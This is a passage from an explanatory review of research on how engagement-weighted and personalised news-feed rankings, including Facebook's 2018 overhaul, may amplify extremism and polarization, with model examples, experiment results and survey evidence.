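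The model's activity curve easily meets this condition, because users at the centre almost never like or share anything. The measured rates differ much less, at 47% to 50% against 30% to 40%. That difference might be too small if opinions followed a strict bell curve, but the participants in that experiment placed themselves towards the two ends more than in the middle when asked about gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. When *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization* fed these opinions and rates into a simulation, extremity and polarization still rose with η.

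For political news on Facebook, the balance probably also favours partisans, because Braghieri and colleagues traced much of the engagement to users with a known political leaning. Comments follow a more pronounced U-shape than shares, so raising the weight on comments is more likely than raising the weight on shares to push a feed into the polarizing case.

### How large the effect might be

The direction of the main result is better supported than its size, which depends heavily on how strongly users favour the top of the list. The published model captures this with a number β (beta), between 1 and 2. The chance of a click on an item contains the factor

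β^((M − r) / M)

where M is the number of items and r is the item's place, counted from the top. Although the text describes β as the advantage of each place over the next, in this formula it is roughly the advantage of first place over last. Users are less than twice as likely to click on the first item as on an equally appealing item at the bottom. The measured advantage of 1.09 per place comes to about 2.2 over a list of ten, slightly more than the formula allows.

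An advantage this small can't produce the simulated results. If the items clicked at η = 0 are 2.4 from the centre on average and follow a bell curve, doubling the clicks on the most distant ones raises the average to about 2.9 at most, well below the simulated 3.6. Doubling the clicks on the most central items lowers it only to about 1.9, whereas the simulation with equal participation reached 1.7. A June 2025 working paper by Germano and colleagues gives the same simulation results with a different formula, in which β does apply to each place in the list. The simulations probably used that version, which gives the top items a much larger advantage.

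With the weaker preference for top items in the published formula, both shifts would be smaller. The effect on real platforms could still be large, because position could matter much more there. Participants in the experiment had to pick one headline from a list of ten, while someone scrolling a feed on a phone may never reach the fortieth post.

The formula for clicks also assumes that an item's average rank improves linearly with its expected popularity. Germano and colleagues needed this approximation because there was no exact solution for the final ranking of more than two items. It is exact for two items. For longer lists, they checked it with 1,000 simulated runs, each with 20 items and 5,000 users, and found a good fit at weights of 1, 20 and 100. The approximation is therefore unlikely to drive the result, at least under the behaviour the model assumes.

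### Opinions, supply and the truth

The main results also require opinions to be roughly symmetrical around the point that divides left from right. They still hold if that point is up to a quarter of a standard deviation from the true answer, or if individual users place it slightly differently. Real audiences can be more lopsided than that. If extreme sites attract more activity on the right than on the left, as they did on Facebook, raising η might lift extreme items mainly on one side.

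A less obvious condition is that the positions of news items must be no more spread out than users' opinions. If publishers were much more extreme than their audience, many items would be so extreme that almost no users held views close enough to like them. A higher η would then shift clicks inwards, towards the partisan positions where active users are, and the average clicked item could become less extreme.

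The results change more when the truth is not at the political centre. Germano and colleagues consider a case in which users divide left from right at 0 but the true answer is 6. Opinions cluster around the truth, so many well-informed users are far from the dividing point and count as extreme, and therefore active, in the model. They like and share accurate items. Giving likes and shares more weight (a higher η) moves those items up the feed, which lowers misinformation while still favouring items far from the political centre.

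One realistic case of this kind is the question of whether human activity is warming the climate. Many people would place the accurate answer on the left, and an item halfway between the two camps would be wrong. The paper's phrase for its main result, "crowding out the truth", therefore applies only where the truth is near the political midpoint. On other questions, the model supports a claim about how extreme content is, but not about how accurate it is. *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026), a simulation study with a different set-up, also found that polarization can occur without a loss of accuracy. Its simulated populations became polarized at many levels of trust, including in runs where credible information had not lost out to misinformation.

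### Users who never change and have no friends

Users in the model arrive once, with fixed opinions and habits. Reading extreme items doesn't make them more extreme or make them tired of politics. Publishers don't change either, since the supply of items f(y) stays the same at every η. The shift towards extreme items could be larger than the model predicts if publishers wrote more of what the ranking rewarded, and smaller if moderates responded to an unpleasant feed by liking and sharing more of what they agreed with. Germano and colleagues link clicks to beliefs only by assuming that readers move some way towards whatever they read.

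In the model, users respond only to items close to their own view. This rule fits likes and shares better than comments, which often come from opponents. The model therefore leaves out moderate posts that rise because of hostile comments. It also leaves out extreme posts that rise further than it predicts because they draw supportive comments from one side and angry comments from the other.

Perhaps the model's biggest simplification is that it leaves out friends and followers. Everyone sees the same list, and every user's like counts equally in it. On Facebook or X, much of what people see comes from accounts they have chosen, and a share mostly reaches the sharer's own contacts. If those contacts tend to agree with the sharer, fewer moderates will see the extreme posts that active users promote, so the effect on moderates will be weaker. Left and right may also move further apart, because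 each side's shares circulate mainly among its own supporters. Germano and colleagues acknowledge the omission and cite work by Acemoglu and co-authors suggesting that networks may strengthen the conflict between engagement and the public interest. In that work, a platform gains engagement by connecting like-minded people, which increases misinformation.

The way networks form can also polarize people. In *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem*, polarization was strongest when users preferred like-minded contacts and replaced their contacts at a moderate rate. When users rarely replaced contacts, they did not sort into camps, and when they replaced them constantly, groups broke up before their members had time to become alike. Two platforms with the same η could therefore have quite different levels of polarization if their users choose contacts differently.

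## How personalised ranking separates left and right

In the model described so far, everyone sees the same list. Germano and colleagues add a second parameter, λ (lambda), which reduces the weight of one political side's activity in the other side's ranking. The platform infers whether a user is left or right of centre, for instance from browsing history, and keeps a separate ranking for each side. A click by a left-leaning user adds 1 point in the left's ranking but only 1 − λ points in the right's, and vice versa. The two rankings are identical when λ = 0, and when λ = 1 each depends only on what users on its own side do.

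### One set of clicks, two lists

Suppose 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning users each click on one of five articles, and the ranking counts only clicks (η = 0).

| Article | Clicks from the left | Clicks from the right | Shared list, λ = 0 | Left's list, λ = 1 | Right's list, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 30 | 5 | 5th (35 points) | 1st | 5th |
| Moderate left | 27 | 10 | 4th (37 points) | 2nd | 4th |
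| Centre | 24 | 26 | 1st (50 points) | 3rd | 3rd |
| Moderate right | 12 | 28 | 2nd (40 points) | 4th | 2nd |
| Far right | 7 | 31 | 3rd (38 points) | 5th | 1st |

The centre article is only the third choice of each side, but it leads the shared list because it draws clicks from both. With full personalisation, it drops to third place on both lists, and each side's most extreme article moves to the top of that side's list. The centre article stays first on both lists until the discount λ reaches about 0.7.

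The discount also applies to likes and shares. A click and a like from a user on the other side add (1 − λ) × (1 + η) points to an article. At λ = 0.9 and η = 100, that is 10.1 points, compared with 101 for a click and a like from one's own side and 1 for an own-side click alone. When η is high, users on the other side who like or share can therefore still count for more than users on one's own side who only click, unless λ is very close to 1.

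### What λ changes in theory

Germano and colleagues prove that a higher λ increases both engagement and polarization at every value of η. Their polarization index measures ideological segregation in clicks. For example, in a feed with only articles at −2 and +2, each side might give 60% of its clicks to its own articles when both sides see the same list. The average click is then at −0.4 on the left and +0.4 on the right, a gap of 0.8. If separate lists raise the own-side share to 80%, the averages move to −1.2 and +1.2, and the gap triples to 2.4.

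Engagement rises because people like and share articles close to their own view. If users in this example like 30% of the own-side articles they open and none of the others, 100 clicks bring 24 likes instead of 18.

A higher λ polarizes clicks even if everyone is equally active, whereas a higher η does so only if extreme users are more active than moderates. On subjects where moderates share as readily as anyone else, a higher η instead draws clicks towards the centre. For such subjects, Germano and colleagues calculate that the best ranking for limiting misinformation and polarization has a very high η and no personalisation. A platform that cares only about engagement would also choose a very high η, but with full personalisation.

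The effect on misinformation is less certain. In the example, the average clicked article is 2 from the centre both before and after the change, because each side only swaps some of the other side's articles for equally extreme ones of its own. Germano and colleagues conclude from this that λ barely affects misinformation, but they do not prove it formally, as they do their results on engagement and polarization.

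*Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (Germano and Sobbrio, 2018) presents an earlier model, of a search engine. In this model, rankings by popularity tend to pool what different people know if users give the ranking enough positive feedback. Personalisation hinders this because a personalised list draws on fewer people's clicks, so it may leave out what the other side has got right.

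The swapping argument also depends on users seeing every article as either left or right, as they do in the model of Germano and colleagues. The five-article table, however, includes a centre article that both sides read, and full personalisation pushes it down both lists. Where such articles exist, a higher λ can both widen the gap between the sides and make the average clicked article more extreme.

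### Ten headlines in random order

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* tests these ideas in experiments with people. It was first released in October 2025, and a conference version followed in August 2026. Germano and Gómez worked on both the theory and the experiments, so this is not an independent test.

The researchers recruited US residents through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced them by gender and political affiliation. The topics were gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, the researchers selected ten articles about a single event, two for each of five political positions from −2 to +2. They took the positions from Ground News, a website that rates the politics of news outlets.

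Participants first placed their view of the topic on a five-point scale. They then saw the ten headlines, each labelled left, centre or right, and clicked on one. After seeing the article, they said whether on social media they would like it, share it, do both or do neither.

In May and June 2025, 432 people did this for all four topics. The headlines were in random order so that the researchers could separate the effect of a headline's place from its appeal. The advantage of 1.09 per place and the like-or-share rates used in the previous section come from this experiment.

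It also measured how far people prefer articles that match their own position. With five positions, chance alone would produce a match 20% of the time. Extreme users chose a match about 1.5 times as often, and centre users about twice as often. Centre users thus had the strongest preference for matching articles, but they were less likely than extreme users to like or share what they read. A ranking that counts only clicks gives full weight to centre users' preference, whereas a ranking dominated by likes and shares gives it less.

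The topic of gender policies was a partial exception to this pattern. Extreme users were less drawn to extreme articles on this topic than on the others, and right-leaning users seemed less active in general.

### Rankings that changed with every click

In a further experiment, the researchers recruited 1,534 people and updated the ranking as they took part, so one participant's choice could change what the next one saw. They compared a neutral ranking (λ = 0, η = 0) with a personalised ranking that strongly rewarded likes and shares (λ = 1, η = 100). The personalised version had separate lists for left-leaning, centre and right-leaning participants.

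The researchers ran each ranking three times on each topic, starting from a random order each time. This made 24 runs, with about 253 participants in each. The software assigned participants to runs at random. It presented every list as search results and did not explain the order. The researchers discarded roughly the first 50 clicks of each run, when the starting order still mattered, and analysed the last 200.

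The table shows the average place of each kind of article, where 1 is the top of the list and 10 the bottom:

| List | Far left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, same for everyone | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalised, left-leaning users | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalised, centre users | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Personalised, right-leaning users | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

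On the neutral list, centrist articles were near the top. With personalisation, far-right articles rose to the top of the right's list and fell almost to the bottom of the left's. On the left's list, moderate-left articles came first, centrist ones second and far-left ones only third. Fraxanet and colleagues found a similar difference between liberals and conservatives on Facebook. In the experiment, though, the difference may also come from the particular headlines, since there were only two for each position on each topic.

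Right-wing articles probably rose partly because participants leaned slightly left on the four topics. A shared list therefore favoured the left's choices, and separate lists removed that influence from what right-leaning participants saw.

With personalised ranking, left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, and about 15% to 20% less on centrist ones, than they did with the neutral ranking. Across all participants, clicks on articles that matched the reader's position rose by 13%. Centre participants' clicks did not change significantly.

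The paper does not specify whether these figures are relative changes or percentage points. If extreme own-side articles had 25% of clicks at first, a relative rise of 20% would bring them to 30%, and a rise of 20 points would bring them to 45%. The measured effect of rank suggests relative changes, since each higher place multiplies the chance of a click by about 1.09. Far-left articles rose by 1.9 places on the left's list, which would make a click about 18% more likely, and far-right articles rose by 4.5 places on the right's list, which would make it about 47% more likely. Competition from other own-side articles that also rose would reduce both gains. An increase from 25% to 45% would be a gain of 80%, far more than the change in places can explain.

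How much centrist articles lost also depends on the baseline. In a random order, every kind of article would have an average position of 5.5. Centrist articles averaged 5.5 on the right's list and 3.9 on the left's, so personalisation took away the prominent place that the neutral ranking had given them, but did not push them below where chance would have put them.

### Results by topic and by run

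The researchers also calculated how extreme the average clicked article was and how far apart the clicks of left and right were:

| Topic | Extremity of clicked articles | Segregation in clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Rose, more than on any other topic | Rose, one of the two largest increases |
| Immigration | Rose | Rose |
| Climate change | Rose, but not significantly | Rose, one of the two largest increases |
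| Gender policies | Rose | Did not rise |

The random-order experiment helps explain the result for gender policies. Separate lists diverge only to the extent that left and right choose different articles, and extreme users were less drawn to extreme articles on this topic.

Confidence in these results depends on how one counts observations. The main tests treat each click as a separate observation, but clicks within a run affect one another, and an article's early luck can last for the rest of the run. The researchers repeated the tests with consecutive clicks grouped into blocks of 10 to 50, and the same results were significant. Grouping clicks accounts for short-term dependence, but not for early luck, which can affect every block in a run.

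The safest unit of analysis is the whole run, and each topic has only three runs per ranking. Even if all three personalised runs scored higher than all three neutral ones, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 20, which is not below the usual 5% threshold. No single topic could therefore have given a significant result on this basis. The agreement between topics is more persuasive, since extremity rose on all four and segregation on three.

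### Which parameter does more

Because λ and η changed together, how much each contributed cannot be determined from the live rankings. Testing them separately would have required two more rankings, one with λ = 1 and η = 0 and the other with λ = 0 and η = 100. The researchers used simulations instead, running each setting 1,000 times with 250 artificial users who behaved as people had in the random-order experiment.

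In the simulations, extremity and segregation rose steadily with each parameter and were highest on every topic when both parameters were at their maximum. Personalisation alone produced more segregation than a high η alone on all four topics. It also produced about as much extremity on gender policies and vaccination, and more on immigration and climate change. In the theory, by contrast, λ barely changes misinformation, which equals extremity when the truth is at the centre. The results probably differ because the simulations include centrist articles and centre users. Centre users strongly favour centrist articles, and full personalisation stops their clicks from affecting the lists that left and right users see.

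Setting η to 100 does not obviously put it at a disadvantage in this comparison, because raising it further would change little. If 40% of clicks come with a like or share, the likes and shares already supply 40 of every 41 points. The effect of η is limited because participation differed only moderately between groups. At η = 100, a click by an extreme user brings an article about 50 points on average, and a click by anyone else brings 31 to 41. Full personalisation, by contrast, reduces the other side's influence to zero. η would matter more in a population where moderates almost never like or share anything, as in the theoretical model.

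The simulations matched the live rankings well. Across the eight combinations of topic and ranking, the correlation between simulated and measured values was 0.88 for both extremity and segregation, and 0.97 for the distribution of clicks. However, these figures are weaker evidence about the separate effects of λ and η than they look. The simulated users' tastes came from real people who had seen the same kinds of lists, so simulated left-leaning users would click mostly on left-leaning articles even if the model got the effects of ranking somewhat wrong. The match also covers only the two rankings that people used. The prediction that personalisation is the stronger driver of segregation is therefore plausible, but the study did not test it on people.

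### From the experiment to a real feed

The effect on a user's whole feed is probably smaller than in the experiment, where every participant had to click on a political article and all ten articles were about the same event. In a real feed, people can scroll past politics or close the app, and most posts are about something else. The researchers suggest that the effect could also be larger, because real users can comment repeatedly, whereas participants could endorse each article only once, and only hypothetically.

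Labelling articles as left, centre or right may have made it easier than usual for people to pick their own side, but behaviour did not change significantly when the researchers showed the outlet's name instead. A more serious problem is that the ratings describe outlets, whose articles can differ widely in slant. Participants often judged articles from the most extreme outlets to be moderate. When the researchers used participants' own judgements instead of the ratings, the preference for like-minded articles was even stronger, so errors in the ratings probably did not create that preference.

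Participants had also told the software where they stood on each topic. A platform has to infer this from behaviour, and a person's general political leaning can be a poor guide to their view of vaccination or immigration. Personalising by general leaning might therefore separate people less cleanly on any one issue. The experiment measured clicks and did not test whether reading the articles changed people's opinions or their feelings about the other side.

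The researchers changed both parameters together because they think platforms do so in practice. Their main example is Facebook's 2018 overhaul. Germano and colleagues interpret its lower multiplier for interactions between strangers as a rise in λ, and the multiplier of 0.3 has the same form as the factor 1 − λ when λ is 0.7. But Facebook discounted strangers, not political opponents. The two discounts have much the same effect for a user whose friends all vote the same way. If a user argues about politics with relatives, however, Facebook's discount could give opponents more influence over the feed, because it reduces the weight of like-minded strangers.

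## What followed Facebook's 2018 change of weights

Researchers have used Facebook's 2018 overhaul as a natural experiment, comparing what happened before and after a change they did not arrange. The comparison is rough because outsiders have no group of users who kept the old feed and because Facebook changed several parts of the ranking at once. Facebook's own staff could see more, and some of their notes became public in 2021.

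### Engagement rose, but not everywhere

Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed the notes to US regulators and Congress. According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018 found that the new ranking had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. Metz describes a more favourable research note from November 2019, which credited MSI with increases in daily users, revenue, and likes and comments between users during 2018.

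Hagey and Horwitz report that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, whereas the note described by Metz recorded more time spent looking at the News Feed. Both could be true if people spent less time in other parts of Facebook.

The gains also varied by country and faded. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September Facebook was combining MSI with more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits. In the model of Germano and colleagues, where users cannot leave, engagement always rises with η. Facebook's users could leave, and in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018 many told the company that their feeds had got worse.

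### What publishers and parties reported

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. Posts about self-care and animals had trouble finding an audience.

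Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. Traffic to ABC News fell by 12% and traffic to Breitbart, a right-wing site, by 46%. The overhaul therefore reduced the reach of publishers in general rather than simply sending readers to partisan outlets. If divisive posts gained any advantage, it was within a smaller total of traffic to publishers.

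Facebook's staff looked into the complaint and reported in a November 2018 memo that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. A provocative headline could attract both clicks and angry comments, so this correlation does not show that the comments caused the clicks. However, Donati and Song later found in their randomised experiment that opposing comments increase clicks.

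Political parties made similar complaints. Facebook researchers wrote in an internal report in April 2019, after a research trip to the European Union, that parties saw far less engagement with positive posts and posts about policy than before the overhaul. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. Parties in Taiwan and India also complained.

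If these accounts are right, the weights changed which posts users saw and also what parties wrote, an effect that Germano and colleagues' model leaves out. But parties also have reason to blame an algorithm for their own choices, and an outside check supports their accounts only in part. Dominik Batorski of Sotrender, a social media analytics firm, examined posts by Poland's main parties for a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes (2021) republished. After 2018, widely shared posts were more likely to be negative, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. Yet the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the main page of the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018. Batorski covered only official pages, and much of the parties' online fighting took place elsewhere.

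Mainstream parties also told Facebook that radical parties had gained too much influence. Confederation, a Polish far-right party, had 664,000 followers, more than any other party in Poland, although it won only 7% of the vote in 2019. The head of its social media team spoke of a "hate algorithm" that suited the party's emotional style. But Confederation was founded only in late 2018, so nobody can compare its reach before and after the overhaul. Its supporters are also younger than those of most other parties, which could partly explain its large following.

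### Which weights Facebook reversed

Facebook later undid parts of the overhaul. These reversals are in some ways more informative than the launch because each changed fewer things.

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, used the leaked documents to trace the weight of the "angry" reaction. Facebook already counted each reaction emoji as five likes in 2017, so the January 2018 overhaul did not raise the weight of reactions relative to likes. If η rose, the increase came from higher weights on comments, messages and reshares, or from a lower value for clicks. Facebook cut the weight of all reaction emojis to four likes later in 2018 and to 1.5 in 2020. In September 2020 it reduced "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

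Staff had argued for such a cut since 2019, when data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts with misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Managers rejected a proposal that year to give the emojis different values. After Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook did not change.

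It is not surprising that this reduced activity so little. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. At 1.5 points each, angry reactions supplied about 0.8% of the points from these three signals. They mattered mainly for the minority of posts that received many of them. Removing the weight on comments would be a much larger change and might well reduce activity.

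High weights also made Facebook's safeguards less effective. The company could halve the score of a post that its software classified as harmful, which was usually enough to push it far down the feed. But scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred points, and a few scored as much as a billion, so a post could still be at the top of the feed after its score was halved.

The second reversal concerned the downstream term, which ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, weakening the term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it to other posts. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially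 reduced meaningful social interactions (MSI). In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Both reversals support the view that the weights affected what users saw. But staff measured misinformation, toxicity and violence, and did not report whether posts became less politically extreme or whether the feeds of left-wing and right-wing users became more similar.

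### Facebook's reply

Facebook rejected the conclusions that journalists drew from the documents. In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson said that US partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed and that engagement with friends and family was better for users' well-being than the alternative. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, argued that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarization, polarization would be rising wherever Facebook is popular, and that it is not. These are reasonable answers to the charge that Facebook is the main cause of political division, but they do not address whether giving more weight to comments and reshares made the feed more divisive than it would otherwise have been.

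In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Nick Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of quoting the company's documents selectively and argued that some proposed fixes would have done more harm than good. Facebook also said that nobody could draw fair conclusions from a "curated selection" out of millions of documents (MPR News, *People or profit?*, 2021). Selection is a real problem because a memo that found no harm was less likely to reach a newspaper, but it affects the general impression more than the individual test results, which these statements did not dispute.

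### Four years of clicks

Fraxanet and colleagues' Facebook data, which did not come from leaks, also show how engagement with news links changed from month to month between 2017 and 2020. To find turning points, the researchers fitted a series of joined straight lines to each signal, such as comments or shares, and noted the months in which the slope changed. Most signals had two turning points, one around the start of 2018 and one in early 2020.

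They also measured ideological segregation in clicks by calculating an ideological gap for each month. Every site has a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the gap is the difference between the average score of the sites conservatives clicked on and the average score of the sites liberals clicked on.

| Period | Engagement with news links | Ideological gap in clicks |
|---|---|---|
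| 2017 | Fell | Narrowed |
| Early 2018 | Began to rise | Widened moderately |
| Until early 2020 | Kept rising | Narrowed gradually |
| Spring 2020 | Fell abruptly | Widened sharply |
| Later in 2020 | Remained on a downward trend | Narrowed moderately |

The first turning point, when Facebook gave comments and reshares more weight, fits the theory. Engagement rose, and the news diets of liberals and conservatives became more different. The share of clicks going to low-quality sites also rose, but only after a sudden drop in March 2018, when a group of very low-rated sites almost disappeared from the data.

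The gap then began to narrow again while engagement was still rising. This is harder to interpret, because in theory a permanently higher η should keep segregation higher. The gap had also been narrowing in 2017, so the overhaul may have caused a single lasting increase on top of a long decline. But a temporary disturbance in early 2018 would have produced much the same pattern.

The rise in engagement also doesn't clearly show an effect of the new weights, because views of news links rose too, and more views would bring more comments by themselves. When Fraxanet and colleagues divided active engagement by views, the ratio rose steadily across the four years. It would be expected to rise faster after January 2018 if the new weights had made people more likely to comment or share, but it did not.

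Links to other sites, including online shops and entertainment sites, showed a similar pattern. This suggests that the cause affected the whole platform and not just news, which is consistent with a change in ranking.

### The puzzle of 2020

At the second turning point, Facebook had reportedly reduced the weight on reshares, and engagement fell. The gap between left and right widened much more than in 2018, although it should have narrowed if a higher weight separates the two sides.

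Fraxanet and colleagues suggest that the balance between signals matters. Facebook reduced the boost for reshares but kept the weight on comments high. Commenting is concentrated at the political extremes, while sharing is spread more evenly, so the change may have increased the relative influence of extreme users. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a moderate article gets two comments and six shares per thousand views, and an extreme one gets four of each:

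| | 30 points per comment, 30 per share | 30 points per comment, 5 per share |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate article | 240 | 90 |
| Extreme article | 240 | 140 |

The two articles tie at first, but the extreme one leads once shares are worth less, although no weight has gone up.

This explanation holds only if extreme articles have a larger advantage in comments than in shares. The evidence on participation is about users, so it doesn't settle whether this is true of articles. Braghieri and colleagues found that extreme articles were far more likely than centrist ones to reach 100 shares, which suggests that a lower weight on shares should have hurt them. The explanation is possible but unproven without comparable figures for comments on the same articles.

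In an internal document quoted by Germano and colleagues, Facebook staff wrote that MSI promoted posts by publishers and politicians mainly through the downstream term, which predicted whether users would reshare them for their friends to discuss. Weakening that term for civic posts would have removed much of the boost that news got from MSI, including the part from comments further down the chain of reshares. That could help explain why engagement with news fell. But if the cut applied only to civic and health posts, it does not explain why engagement with other links also fell.

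Fraxanet and colleagues chose March 2020 as the most likely month for the update but could not rule out February or April. The COVID-19 pandemic reached the US in the same weeks and changed both what people wanted to read and what publishers wrote. The researchers found that the supply of conservative content grew in this period and clicks on far-right sites rose sharply. The rise in clicks came mainly from conservatives, but centrists and users without a political score also shifted slightly to the right, while liberals' reading changed little. The ranking change could have caused this uneven shift if far-right sites drew more comments than far-left ones, but the pandemic could also have caused it if right-wing sites covered it differently from other sites.

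The November 2020 presidential election came too late to explain a jump in the spring by itself, but the campaign may have added to it. Facebook also intervened again before the vote. *How Facebook's Algorithmic Tweaks Affected Engagement with News URLs over Time* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk by the researcher Fabio Giglietto, who analysed about 130,000 links shared in the US over six years. On average, each share brought a link about 56 more views, but the number varied considerably with Facebook's policies. From the third quarter of 2020, Facebook heavily penalised partisan sharing, and high-quality news sites gained. The earlier pattern returned when Facebook withdrew the penalty. The penalty may be why the ideological gap narrowed later in 2020, and it makes the effect of any one weight hard to isolate in that year.

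A comparison group would help, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) uses one to study later changes. It compares reactions to news posts with reactions to posts by shops, sports leagues and streaming services, which a policy aimed at news should not affect. This method is of little use for January 2018, when Facebook changed the ranking of everything. It would suit the 2020 cut better, but engagement with other links fell similarly, which suggests that such a comparison would find only a small effect on engagement.

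### Local parties in the US

Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, studied the Facebook pages of more than a thousand local US parties. For years, Democratic and Republican pages had drawn similar engagement. Near the end of 2018, the Republican pages pulled ahead. The share counts, from Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, are striking:

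| Shares of posts | January–June 2018 | January–June 2019 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Democratic parties | 222,297 | 800,659 | 3.6 times |
| Local Republican parties | 150,862 | 1,684,586 | 11.2 times |

Democratic parties posted more often than Republican ones during this period, so the number of posts does not explain the difference. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that the difference did not appear on Twitter, which makes a general surge of Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation.

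However, the timing doesn't fit the January overhaul well. Republican pages drew fewer shares than Democratic ones throughout the first half of 2018, when the new weights were already in force. The delay could be due to a later adjustment to the ranking, the November 2018 congressional elections or a slow change in how parties wrote their posts. Reuning accepts that the cause can't be established without access to the algorithm. The data also cover only which party gained, not whether its posts were extreme.

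### Survey answers in Italy

Germano and colleagues used surveys in Italy and the US to look for changes in political views around January 2018. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change over time in a group exposed to the new ranking and subtracts the change in a less exposed group. If the share of people with strong views rises by six points in the first group and one point in the second, the estimated effect is five points. This estimate is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new ranking.

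The Italian data come from regular Ipsos polls between June 2017 and June 2018. Ipsos did not ask about Facebook, so the researchers compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not. Respondents who placed themselves on the left, right, extreme left or extreme right counted as non-moderate, and those who chose the centre, centre-left or centre-right counted as moderate.

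| | Non-moderate position | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 26,558 | 14,837 |
| Average before the overhaul | 36% | 1.21 |
| Additional rise among internet users | 4.6 points | 0.067 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.3 to 7.9 points | 0.01 to 0.13 |

The index of affective polarization is based on polls in which respondents rated how likely they were to vote for each party, from 0 to 10. The researchers treated these ratings as a measure of sympathy. A respondent's index is the square root of the average distance between their ratings and their own mean rating, with larger parties counting for more. With two equally large parties, someone who rated them 10 and 0 would score about 2.2, and someone who rated them 6 and 4 would score 1. Because the ratings are about voting, a loyal voter can have a high score without disliking anyone.

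The rise of 0.067 is about 0.12 of a standard deviation, based on the standard deviation of 0.57 in the article's table. For a typical respondent, it means an increase in the average distance from about 1.5 to 1.6 points on the ten-point scale. The article describes the rise as around 0.9 of a standard deviation, which would be a very large effect, but that figure is inconsistent with its table.

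Internet use is an imprecise proxy for Facebook use. About 60% of Italians were on Facebook, so the comparison group must have included many Facebook users. If Facebook caused the change, the estimate may be too low. But the internet group also read news sites and used other platforms, so the estimate would also include the effects of any changes there.

The polls also compare groups rather than following the same people over time. Suppose 360 of 1,000 people who get their political opinions online are non-moderate. If about 110 of the moderates stop using the internet for this purpose, the non-moderate share rises to roughly 40.6%, the same increase as in the study, even though nobody has changed their mind. Germano and colleagues adjusted for age, education, occupation and other traits, which reduces this problem but cannot rule out a change in who gets their political opinions online among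 people with the same measured traits.

The general election of March 2018 is the most serious alternative explanation. Before the overhaul, trends in how people placed themselves politically were similar among internet users and others. The difference between the two groups became statistically significant only in about the third month after the overhaul, close to the election. People's views may take time to respond to a new feed, but the campaign could also have had a greater effect on those who follow politics online.

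In the simplest version of the analysis, affective polarization rose by 0.126 among people who did not rely on the internet and by 0.049 more among those who did. Most of the increase was therefore common to both groups, which points to causes other than the change of weights. The election is an obvious candidate.

Germano and colleagues repeated the analysis without the interviews from January to March 2018 and extended the later period to December. The estimates rose slightly, to 5.0 points for non-moderate views and 0.080 for affective polarization, so heightened feelings during the campaign are unlikely to have produced the result alone. The election could still have affected the estimates, because everyone interviewed from April onwards had lived through it and knew who had won.

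### Survey answers in the US

The US data show directly who used Facebook. They come from six Pew Research Center surveys, three before the overhaul (January 2016, July 2016 and August 2017) and three after it (May 2018, July 2018 and July 2019). The researchers compared Facebook users with people who used only other social media. They counted respondents as non-moderate if they called themselves very liberal or very conservative, a stricter definition than in Italy.

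Before the overhaul, 19% of respondents were non-moderate. Afterwards, the share rose 7.2 percentage points more among Facebook users than among users of other platforms. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 13.9 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or very large. The surveys lacked the questions needed to measure affective polarization.

With so few surveys, it is hard to check whether the two groups were on similar paths before 2018. Germano and colleagues found no significant difference in earlier trends, but three surveys can reveal only a large one. They also tried shorter periods:

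| Surveys included | Estimated effect | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| All six, 2016–2019 | 7.2 points | Yes |
| July 2016 to July 2018 | 8.4 points | Yes |
| August 2017 to July 2018 | 7.1 to 7.8 points | No |

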